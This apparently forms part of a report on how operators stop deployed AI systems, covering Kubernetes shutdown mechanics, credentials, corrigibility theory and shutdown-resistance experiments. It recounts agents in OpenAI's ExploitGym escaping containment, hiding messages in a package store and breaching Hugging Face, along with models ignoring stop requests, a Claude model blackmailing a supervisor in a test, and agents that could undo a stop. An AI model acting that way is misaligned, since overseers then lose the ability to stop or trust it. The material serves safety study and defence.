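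### A declared number and a loop that restores it

Kubernetes runs programs in containers and groups containers that belong together into a Pod. Each instance in the two-site deployment is one Pod. A set of servers under one orchestrator is a cluster, and sites A and B each have one. A small program called the kubelet runs on every server and starts and stops its Pods. A central API server keeps the records and receives all requests, including those from administrators.

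Administrators usually declare how many copies of a Pod they want, 32 at site A, and a program called a controller maintains that number. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat. The temperature set on the dial is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off to bring them together. For as long as it runs, a controller keeps comparing the number of Pods that exist with the number declared, and creates or deletes Pods to remove any difference.

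According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, which describes the object that holds the declared number of Pods, the controller replaces Pods that end "for any reason". If an administrator kills a misbehaving instance, the controller therefore creates a new one, just as it would after a server broke. Setting the declared number to zero changes the desired state, so the controller deletes every Pod and creates none.

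Administrators should set the instance count to zero in the Deployment, the higher-level object that usually manages the ReplicaSet. If they change only the ReplicaSet, the Deployment may restore the old count. An autoscaler, which adjusts the count to the load, can undo a partial reduction. If someone cuts 32 instances to four, for example, the autoscaler may soon raise the number again. Some companies also keep the declared state in a code repository and run a controller that copies it into the cluster, so they have to set the count to zero in the repository too. An emergency procedure should therefore record, for each service, which setting overrides the others.

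### Signal, grace period, kill

Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* sets out how a Pod ends:

1. The API server marks the Pod as terminating and sets a deadline, by default 30 seconds away.
2. If the Pod has a clean-up command, the kubelet runs it.
3. The main process in each container receives a TERM signal, which is a request to finish.
4. Meanwhile the Pod loses its place among the destinations for ordinary traffic, so new requests go elsewhere.
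5. At the deadline, any process still running receives a KILL signal, which no program can catch or ignore.

This resembles the orderly stop with a timer that machine builders use. The program has time to save its work but can't delay the stop much. A clean-up command that overruns gets two more seconds. The wait can also start again from the beginning if someone restarts the kubelet during it. Whoever writes the Pod's specification can set a longer grace period, which suits a training job that has to save a large checkpoint. An administrator can override that setting when deleting the Pod.

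If an administrator forces the deletion of a Pod, the API server erases its record at once, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the program has ended. Kubernetes warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". For example, if the server running the Pod has lost its network connection, the instance can keep running after it has disappeared from every list. Feldgoise and colleagues include verification among the questions that anyone ordering a shutdown should settle. Verification here should not rely on the orchestrator alone. Power readings from the racks are a useful independent check, because a busy accelerator draws far more electricity than an idle one.

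### Stopping 64 instances

Suppose an operator acts at 14:00, every instance uses its full 30 seconds, and a new instance needs five minutes to load the weights.

| Action at 14:00 | Instances running at 14:01 | Instances running at 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the process of one instance | 63 | 64 |
| Delete one Pod | 63 | 64 |
| Delete all 64 Pods | 0 | 64 |
| Stop the kubelet on all 64 servers | 64 | 64 |
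| Set the number to zero at site A | 32 | 32 |
| Set the number to zero at both sites | 0 | 0 |

When someone kills only the process, the kubelet restarts it on the same server. If the process keeps dying, the kubelet keeps restarting it indefinitely, doubling the wait between attempts from 10 seconds up to a maximum of five minutes, according to the Kubernetes documentation. If an automated monitor kills a process whenever it misbehaves, a new copy will therefore start every few minutes.

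Deleting all 64 Pods is the mistake most likely to mislead an operator, because the service does stop. Every check shows it as down for about five minutes before all 64 instances come back.

Stopping the kubelets also fails, because pods keep running without them. The orchestrator is therefore not fail-closed, and an operator who shuts it down first can no longer use it to stop the instances in an orderly way.

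Setting the number to zero at both sites takes two commands and about half a minute, whereas refusing a chip licence took almost 91 hours to stop the same instances in the earlier example. The servers stay on, and anything else on them keeps running. If the agent's harness has its own Pod, the operator can stop that one agent and leave all 64 instances serving other users, which isn't possible at any of the lower shutdown points.

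### Work that is waiting, scheduled or delegated

Kubernetes keeps a declared number of Pods running for services meant to run permanently. It runs tasks that end, such as a training run or an evaluation, as Jobs. A Job retries failed Pods up to a limit. An administrator can suspend a Job, which sends the TERM signal to its running Pods and prevents new ones until somebody resumes it, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

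A Job can also have a deadline. When it passes, Kubernetes ends all the Job's Pods, even if retries remain, and nothing restarts the Job automatically. Suspending and resuming the Job resets the clock, however. A deadline is a modest safeguard, but it works on an agent that everyone has forgotten about, because it needs no alarm or human decision. Limiting how long agents run is also useful because OpenAI found, when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the environment meant to contain them.

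Schedules need separate treatment. Kubernetes' *CronJob* describes the object that starts Jobs at set times. Suspending this object does not stop Jobs that are already running. Runs skipped during the suspension count as missed, and if the schedule has no limit on late starts, missed work can begin as soon as someone lifts the suspension. An operator who suspends an hourly agent task on Friday evening and lifts the suspension on Monday may therefore start the agent before anyone has checked it. After more than 100 missed runs, however, the controller starts nothing and logs an error.

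Companies often keep agents' tasks in a queue that runs as a separate service. Stopping the instances leaves the tasks in the queue, and the next instance to start will pick them up. Freezing the queue is better than emptying it, because investigators will want to know what was in it.

Agents also start other agents, and OpenAI trains its frontier models to delegate tasks to subagents this way. A subagent inside its parent's container ends when the container does, but one that runs as a separate Job can outlast its parent. Even where Kubernetes records which object owns which Pods, an administrator can delete the owner and leave the Pods running. Labeling every workload with the task and agent it came from helps, because one command can then select all the workloads from a given task or agent. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or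 task.

The operator should stop schedules, queues and autoscalers before stopping the instances, because the first three can create new work during the shutdown.

### Revoking an agent's credentials

An agent's credentials outlast its process, and how quickly an operator can revoke them depends on how the receiving service checks them. If the service looks up a key in its own records each time, deleting the record takes effect immediately. Many services accept signed tokens and check only the signature and the expiry date. Such a token usually works until it expires, unless the service also checks a list of revoked tokens or the issuer replaces the signing key. Replacing the key invalidates every token signed with the old one, including those of legitimate programs.

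Short-lived tokens avoid most of this trouble. If a token lasts an hour and only a running Pod can renew it, stopping the Pod also ends its access within the hour. This arrangement fails closed, like the one-hour lease on a model's decryption key.

Shared credentials have the opposite effect. If a hundred agents use the same password, an operator can't cut off one without cutting off the rest, and will hesitate to do so. The logs are also less useful because they show the same name for every agent. An agent may also hold credentials that its operator never issued. Only the service that accepts those credentials can revoke them, so the operator has to persuade another company to act.

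### OpenAI's decisions in June and July 2026

All of these problems appeared in the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was running models, mainly a research model it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in isolated containers without direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

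| Date | What happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning leads responders to an ExploitGym run | Nothing |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the package store | The package store and the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | Nothing |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
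| 19 July | Another alert leads responders to ExploitGym | Active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Evidence connects the agents to the Hugging Face breach | All new ExploitGym runs and most network access for research containers |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI traces other uses of the research model and its relatives | Their workloads, training and inference |

The June alert worked. OpenAI says its responders correctly traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that another internal team had seen the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, a month earlier. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. An evaluation has no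 customers, and stopping one does little more than delay its result, so this should have been among the easiest shutdown decisions to get right.

An outage prompted a closer look. The agents' traffic overwhelmed the package store late on 4 July, and while restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version with tighter restrictions was running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. New workloads no longer received the shared credential that many research jobs had used.

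These measures dealt with the flaw the agents had exploited, but the same models then went back to the same test. The incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

OpenAI did not intervene during the intrusion because it did not know about it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the delay at about a week. Stopping a few agents would have achieved little in any case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in separate containers used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of its three investigators. The agents' notes and stolen credentials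 stayed in the package store, where agents in later runs could find them. If a shutdown ends every process but leaves such a store untouched, the next agent can carry on from the same place.

On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets. Stopping the runs ended only the processes that existed at that moment. By the next day OpenAI had also blocked ExploitGym from launching, which prevented new runs just as setting a service's declared number of instances to zero prevents the orchestrator from starting new ones.

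Much of the remaining work was clearing up what the agents had made. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six Pods that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages. Stopping the evaluation would have left all of these in place. OpenAI also found Hugging Face users' credentials among the agents' files and had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own breach.

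Stopping the research model everywhere took even longer. Workloads using its family of models were reportedly all off by 23 July, and OpenAI locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. An orchestrator can end a job in half a minute, but only if someone knows the job exists. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little traffic and which it had only just identified.

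This account of the decisions comes from OpenAI alone. METR concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and treated the company's investigation process and planned remedies as out of scope.

OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages do not answer within a short time. This software would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the staff answered and decided to let the run continue.

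### Keeping the controls away from the workload

The orchestrator is the shutdown point to which an AI system is most likely to have legitimate access. An instance that only answers questions needs no permissions on the orchestrator's API server, and a careful administrator gives it none. But an agent that writes and deploys software has to read logs, start test jobs and restart services, and companies increasingly give agents this work.

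An account that can lower a declared number can usually raise it too, and an account that can create Jobs can start new work after a stop. If the declared state is in a code repository, an account that can change the repository can in effect change the cluster. The agent in the two-site deployment holds credentials for a repository, so the company should check what that repository controls.

The program that carries out a shutdown should also run outside the cluster. Kubernetes lets companies run their own controllers either as Pods in the cluster or outside it. Running the shutdown program inside is more convenient, but anyone who gains administrator rights over the cluster can then delete it. The July incident makes this a practical concern. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI mentions no attempt by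 the agents to block the shutdown, but their access could have helped them interfere with its trigger.

OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack the control environment itself. It is adding network restrictions that neither a workload nor a compromised service can alter, and separate controls at the container and cluster levels. With this separation, an agent that may not scale a service down can't do all the work of a human administrator. That limitation seems acceptable for most companies, because a person can approve the few changes that affect whether a system can be stopped while the agent handles the rest.

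### What the AI system can perceive, influence and route around

In an orderly stop, the instance's software receives the TERM signal up to 30 seconds before the instance ends, but the model gets this information only if that software passes it on. An agent with permission to read the cluster's records can also see which Pods are terminating, which schedules are suspended and the current declared number of instances. An operator who doesn't want to give notice can shorten the grace period, but then loses whatever the program would have saved in that time.

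A process without permissions on the API server can delay the stop only until its grace period runs out, but an agent that has them may be able to reverse the stop. Whether an agent can resist therefore depends much less on how capable it is than on its permissions, which an administrator may have set years ago for another purpose. If operators suspect that the agents have taken over the orchestrator, they can still use the management controllers to force the servers off without going through it.

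The orchestrator controls only its own cluster, so scaling the jobs to zero at site A does not affect site B or the computer that the agent rented from a cloud provider.

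## The model itself: trained acceptance of shutdown, and removal of the weights

An operator can stop one agent without ending any instance by telling it to stop. The message enters the model's input like any other text, and the model's response depends on the behaviour trained into its weights. An operator can also remove the weights so that no new instance can start.

People use "shutting down the model" to mean either telling it to stop or removing its weight files. Telling it to stop works only if the model complies, and leaves every file in place. Removing the files doesn't depend on compliance, but the 64 instances in the two-site deployment have already loaded the weights into memory and will keep running.

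### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" to the field for a system that accepts correction. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. Any new system it builds has to be corrigible too.

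Designers can't assume that a system will accept shutdown, because it can pursue almost any goal better while it is running. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system can therefore have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct.

An obvious remedy is to make shutdown valuable to the system as well. Soares and colleagues examine this for an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a numerical value. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and people will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can interfere to change that probability to 0.1 or 0.9, but doing so lowers the value of normal operation to 9. The table uses these illustrative figures to give the expected value of each choice.

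| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If shutdown is worth 4 to the agent, it does best by obstructing the button; if shutdown is worth 16, it does best by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only if the value lies between 7.75 and 10.25, and that range shrinks towards exactly 10 as interference gets easier. Designers would have to keep the value in that range while the system's prospects change from hour to hour. An agent that is exactly indifferent to shutdown also gains nothing by repairing a broken button. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

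They also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still stood to gain from deception would have reason to look for forms of it that the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist but can't. If a system did resist, every breaker and licence in the earlier sections would be that kind of restraint. That is a good reason to work on training as well, while keeping the breaker.

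### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruption without planning to, if interruptions reduce its reward during training. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, staff switch the robot off and bring it in. An outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended.

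A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent does so depends on a detail of how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of what each action is worth and move it towards a target after every step:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

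Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. An interruption forces the agent's next action, which affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

The theory requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if interruptions always succeed. So during learning, a press of the stop button must sometimes have no effect, with the chance of success rising towards certainty over time. The theory also deals mainly with habits that past interruptions create. It is less useful for a model that reads about a coming shutdown in its instructions and works out what this means for its task.

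### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

As an illustration, take an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise.

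- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Waiting for a person who judges perfectly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person vetoes the bad case.
- Waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time, in either direction, is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

Even the fallible person improves on the robot's own judgement, so the robot has a reason to keep its off-switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait as

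Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the action is worth to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person judges perfectly. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

If the robot is instead 99% sure of the +10, acting at once is worth 9.7, while waiting for the person who errs 20% of the time is worth 7.88. Δ is therefore −1.82, and the robot no longer has an incentive to wait. At that confidence, the person would have to err less than about 2% of the time to be worth consulting. The paper's own model is more favorable to the human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper's example of someone the robot should not defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car.

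This incentive is weakest when the system is confident and wrong, which is when an operator needs the switch most. The toddler example obscures this problem by making it sound reasonable for a confident machine to overrule a person.

Soares and colleagues had already raised another objection, that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure which drugs would achieve this and run careful tests to find out. It would still resist when the programmers tried to stop it from drugging people, because it doesn't count their protest as evidence about its goal.

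### Thornley's shutdown problem and the replies to it

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems then show why this is hard, for agents whose preferences meet a few conditions that sound harmless:

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.
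2. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now in order to influence a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The third theorem describes a real trade-off, because a company wants an agent to be patient if it works for two days before producing any results.

A possible way out is to break one of the conditions deliberately. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Preferring one option to another means only that the agent would reliably choose it. A POST agent that makes paperclips would always choose more paperclips over fewer when the trajectories are the same length. It would choose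 at random between a short trajectory and a long one, however many paperclips it could make in the long one.

People have milder versions of these seemingly incoherent preferences. Thornley describes choosing at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choosing mint with chips over plain mint. Under some further conditions, a POST agent behaves as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any moment, so it has no reason to put effort into avoiding shutdown. Developers train such an agent by lowering its reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length. This has worked so far in simple agents that move around a small grid.

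Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes an agent less useful. In a game that lasts two moves, with a button that adds three more, an ordinary agent tends to press the button and collect more coins. A POST agent presses it only about half the time, even if the extra moves would earn it far more coins. Thornley defends POST on the grounds that the agent still does its best within whatever time it gets. That may be enough for short tasks, but much useful work gets done only if the agent keeps running long enough to finish it.

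Another proposal, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), is to give an AI system the goal of being shut down, so that a system that escapes control switches itself off before it does harm. Such a system might provoke people into pressing the button, as in the bottom row of the table above, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game like Hadfield-Menell's, in which the robot can block a shutdown, cause one or defer to the person.

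Thorstad also doubts that the theorems support the fear behind them, that people could not switch off a system heading for catastrophe. Thornley's agent chooses before anyone has asked it for anything. Thorstad's dog would like to eat the food it finds on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request would also be evidence that the agent should stop, since people rarely demand an emergency stop for no reason.

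Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a similar result in 2023. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and show that in some new situations most of those goals give the agent a reason to stay on. Thorstad replies that models apply what they have learned to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either.

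This reply is persuasive about what a well-trained model could do, but it holds only if the model treats a stop request as a reason to stop, which experiments can test.

### What models do when someone tells them to stop

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, published the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

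Those models had an instruction to finish the problems but none to accept the shutdown. When the experimenters added one, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they told it that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2% when they told it to put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the instructions were ambiguous. By Thorstad's account, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the team gave as a reason that the system would be wiped and replaced with a more capable one, which should have increased resistance if the models had been protecting themselves. Confusion about which instruction took priority seems to explain most of these results better, though it fits Grok 4 less well.

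The explanation matters less to an operator than the result. People write emergency messages in a hurry, so a stop that works only when the message is carefully worded will sometimes fail when they need it.

Developers have seen behaviour that is harder to explain as confusion. Thorstad recounts a test in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to get a shutdown cancelled. Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests.

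Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, addressed the ambiguity directly in *ShutdownMod*. They insert an explicit request to stop into a recording of an agent at work and look at the agent's next response. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials.

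Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work through a text command line. The next table gives the Terminal-Bench results by model, and its last two columns come from separate runs without a signature check. In the planted case, the request appeared in a file or query result that the agent read as part of its task, so the right response was to continue the task.

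| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

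The columns suggest that much of the apparent resistance to shutdown comes from doubt about who is asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests it couldn't verify, but none of those it could. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the planted ones. A company that wants its agents to obey stop messages should therefore sign the messages so that the agents can verify them.

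Verifying the signature on a shutdown request doesn't ensure that the model will comply. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the unfinished task first. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was told that it was near its budget limit and explicitly ordered to stop, it took the message as a reason to "quickly apply the fix". Without the signature check, the agent kept working without refusing in 77% of failures, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss most of them.

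Even a low rate of non-compliance matters when a company runs many agents. Suppose each of the 64 instances is running one agent and the company sends every agent a stop message. If each agent has a 0.3% chance of failing to comply, independently of the others, the chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.997^64, or about one in six. At 11.7%, seven or eight would probably carry on.

The rates also depend on what counts as resistance. Biyani and colleagues count any further work on the task as non-compliance. Under the more lenient grading guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), an agent that offers to finish up or write handover notes scores zero, while pleading, bargaining or asking for a postponement counts as resistance. An operator dealing with a slow loss of money might welcome the handover notes, but one dealing with an intrusion would want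 the agent to run no further commands.

ShutdownMod tests only what happens after a shutdown request arrives, which leaves out an important part of Thornley's problem. An agent that talked its operator out of sending a request would get a perfect score. The tests also give agents their goals in the instructions, so they reveal little about a model that acquired a harmful goal in training.

### Stopping an agent through text on a web page

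A website under attack by someone else's agent has no access to the model, the harness or the orchestrator, but it controls the text the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark for measuring whether such text can stop an agent in the middle of a harmful task.

The experiments use 550 prompts that ask agents to carry out eight kinds of misuse, such as collecting personal data. The stopping text is on the second page each agent visits, so every agent that gets that far reads it. The main score is the share of agents that stop as soon as they read the text, excluding those that had already refused the task. A 2026 revision covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3.

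| Stopping text | Average share stopped |
|---|---|
| Wording chosen by a learning algorithm | 47.1% |
| Handwritten instruction to stop | 46.3% |
| Legal notice citing computer-misuse laws | 22.6% |
| String of characters optimised against another model | 3.7% |

The share of agents stopped varied very widely around these averages. The algorithm's text stopped 98% of agents in the best combination of model and set-up. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Google's Gemma 4. Unlike a breaker, which opens regardless of which model is running, text works only through the model's response to it. The clearest example is the legal notice, which stopped 73% of ordinary GPT-5.2 agents but almost none that ran on a model whose safety training had been removed. Rates also fell when the person deploying the agent had told it to disregard such text.

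These texts also stop legitimate agents, which is as large a problem. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 legitimate tasks on pages without any of these texts. It completed 0.8% with the handwritten instruction on the page, 1.6% with the legal notice, and 22.0% with the algorithm's text. A shop that put one of these texts on every page would stop its customers' shopping assistants as well as attackers. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment or bulk-export pages.

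The signature check that helped in ShutdownMod can't easily be applied to this method, because a company can give its own agents a key to trust, but a website has no such arrangement with a stranger's agent. Lee and colleagues regard their texts as a stopgap until websites and agents share an authenticated channel. Even then, the channel would stop an attacker's agent only if that agent honoured it.

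### Withdrawing and deleting the weights

DeepMind's team told models that someone would wipe them. Wiping a large commercial model is harder than it sounds because so many copies exist.

A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. In the two-site deployment, each site stores a copy, and each of the 64 servers has another in its accelerators' memory and perhaps one on a local disk to speed up restarts. The company will also have backups, checkpoints from training and compressed versions for cheaper hardware. Its teams may have trained further versions for particular customers, and deleting the original does not delete those.

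Withdrawing the weights, unlike deleting them, blocks access to the files but keeps them.

| Action | Instances still running | What a restart would take |
|---|---|---|
| Set the declared number to zero at both sites | 0 | A command at each site |
| Withdraw every stored copy | 64, falling as instances crash or restart | Someone restores access |
| Delete the main files at both sites | 64, falling only where no local copy remains | A backup or other copy |
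| Stop every instance, then delete every copy | 0 | Training a new model |

Ordinary deletion often removes only a file's entry in the drive's index, and the data remain until something overwrites them. Backup systems are designed to undo deletions, whether accidental or malicious. Many keep old versions for a set period, and some let nobody erase them before it ends. If that period is 30 days, a company that orders deletion today may still have a usable copy four weeks later. If every copy is encrypted, destroying all the keys makes the copies unusable much sooner.

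Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone. A company can search its own storage, but only for versions it knows about. The checkpoint that OpenAI identified late in July is an example.

Deletion is also a poor emergency measure because it can't be undone. The alarm may turn out to be false, and training a replacement can take months. Deletion would destroy evidence that the House bill would require companies to preserve. Stopping the instances and withdrawing the files achieves nearly everything an operator needs on the first day. The company can decide about deletion later, when the main remaining risk is that someone steals the files or starts the model again.

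None of this is available for open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. The developer can take down its own page but can't recall the copies. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model with the highest non-compliance rate in ShutdownMod, has open weights. Its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so people can run it on a single H100 accelerator that they own.

Trained acceptance of shutdown is no more secure in open weights, because other people can change the training. Lee and colleagues used the most popular altered version of a Qwen model on Hugging Face to test a model without safety training. It never refused a harmful task unprompted. A developer can publish a better-behaved version later, but users don't have to install it.

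### A mechanism inside the system it is meant to stop

This mechanism requires the model to read the stop request, so the model always has notice of it, whereas a forced power-off gives no such notice. A capable model may also recognise that the request is a test, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real one. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the developer sessions, the average estimate rose from 43% before the request to 79% after it, and for the two benchmarks it was above 90% throughout. Lee and colleagues cite audits in which Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model could recognise shutdown scenarios as tests without saying so.

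The model has complete influence over this mechanism, because the decision to stop is its own output and there is no separate part for an engineer to put out of its reach. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the paradox of a very capable system that accepts constraints it could overcome. Either the system values accepting them, which assumes that training has already succeeded, or it is constrained by something in its architecture, or it isn't capable enough to get free. The paper also leaves open the possibility that such a system might accept correction because it reasons that human trust is worth keeping.

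Thornley lists several reasons why training may fail to make a model accept shutdown. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the model may learn something unintended even when they reward the right behaviour. Developers can't yet check what the model has learned, and it might begin working against them partway through training.

An agent's compliance also doesn't guarantee that the whole system stops. In ShutdownMod, the controller blocks the agent's commands and records whether the agent chooses to stop, which doesn't establish that any process has ended. *Human Control* (2023) formalizes this distinction, using one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for whether the system and all its subagents have shut down. An agent can decide to obey a stop request while a program it started an hour ago keeps running on the rented computer, and the other 63 instances haven't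 received the request. To benefit from a model's cooperation without relying on it, an operator can send the request first, allow a few seconds for a handover, and then have the orchestrator end the process.

Removing files is different, because a running instance cannot sense that someone has deleted the copy it started from. But an agent with access to the storage system could see the files disappear, and one with permission to write there could restore them. It could do this without any wish to survive, because restoring missing files is part of the job if a company has assigned it to look after backups.

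## The API gateway and the network edge

An instance works only on the requests that reach it, whether or not the weight files stay in storage. Requests from outside users come through the API gateway, which makes it the highest shutdown point. The gateway controls inbound traffic, and a company uses it to decide who can use the model. Firewalls and similar tools control outbound traffic, which determines what an agent can reach while it works. A company can block traffic in either direction and leave the other open.

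### What happens to a request

A customer's program sends the two-site deployment a request containing a key, the name of a model and some text. A gateway typically handles it in five steps:

1. It looks up the key to find the account, and refuses the request if someone has revoked the key or suspended the account.
2. It checks the account's limits, such as requests per minute, and whether the account may use that model.
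3. It may run a filter over the text.
4. It translates the model's name into a particular version and picks an instance at site A or site B.
5. It may filter the answer, then records the usage and returns the answer to the customer.

A refusal at any step keeps the user from the model, even when the model is running well. On 17 July 2026, a mistaken demand for usage credits stopped people from selecting Fable 5 in Anthropic's products for 71 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5648* (2026).

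The filters are often AI systems themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller models that check each interaction for dangerous cybersecurity work and block the response if they find it. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The gateway sends a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

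Blocking requests by model name can also leave the underlying model in service. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. If only one name were blocked, the model would still be available under the other.

### From one key to the whole model

These steps differ widely in how much use they let an operator stop. The table shows their effects on the two-site deployment when all 64 instances are running.

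| Stop at the gateway | Who is affected | Instances of the current model still running |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one key | Programs that use that key | 64 |
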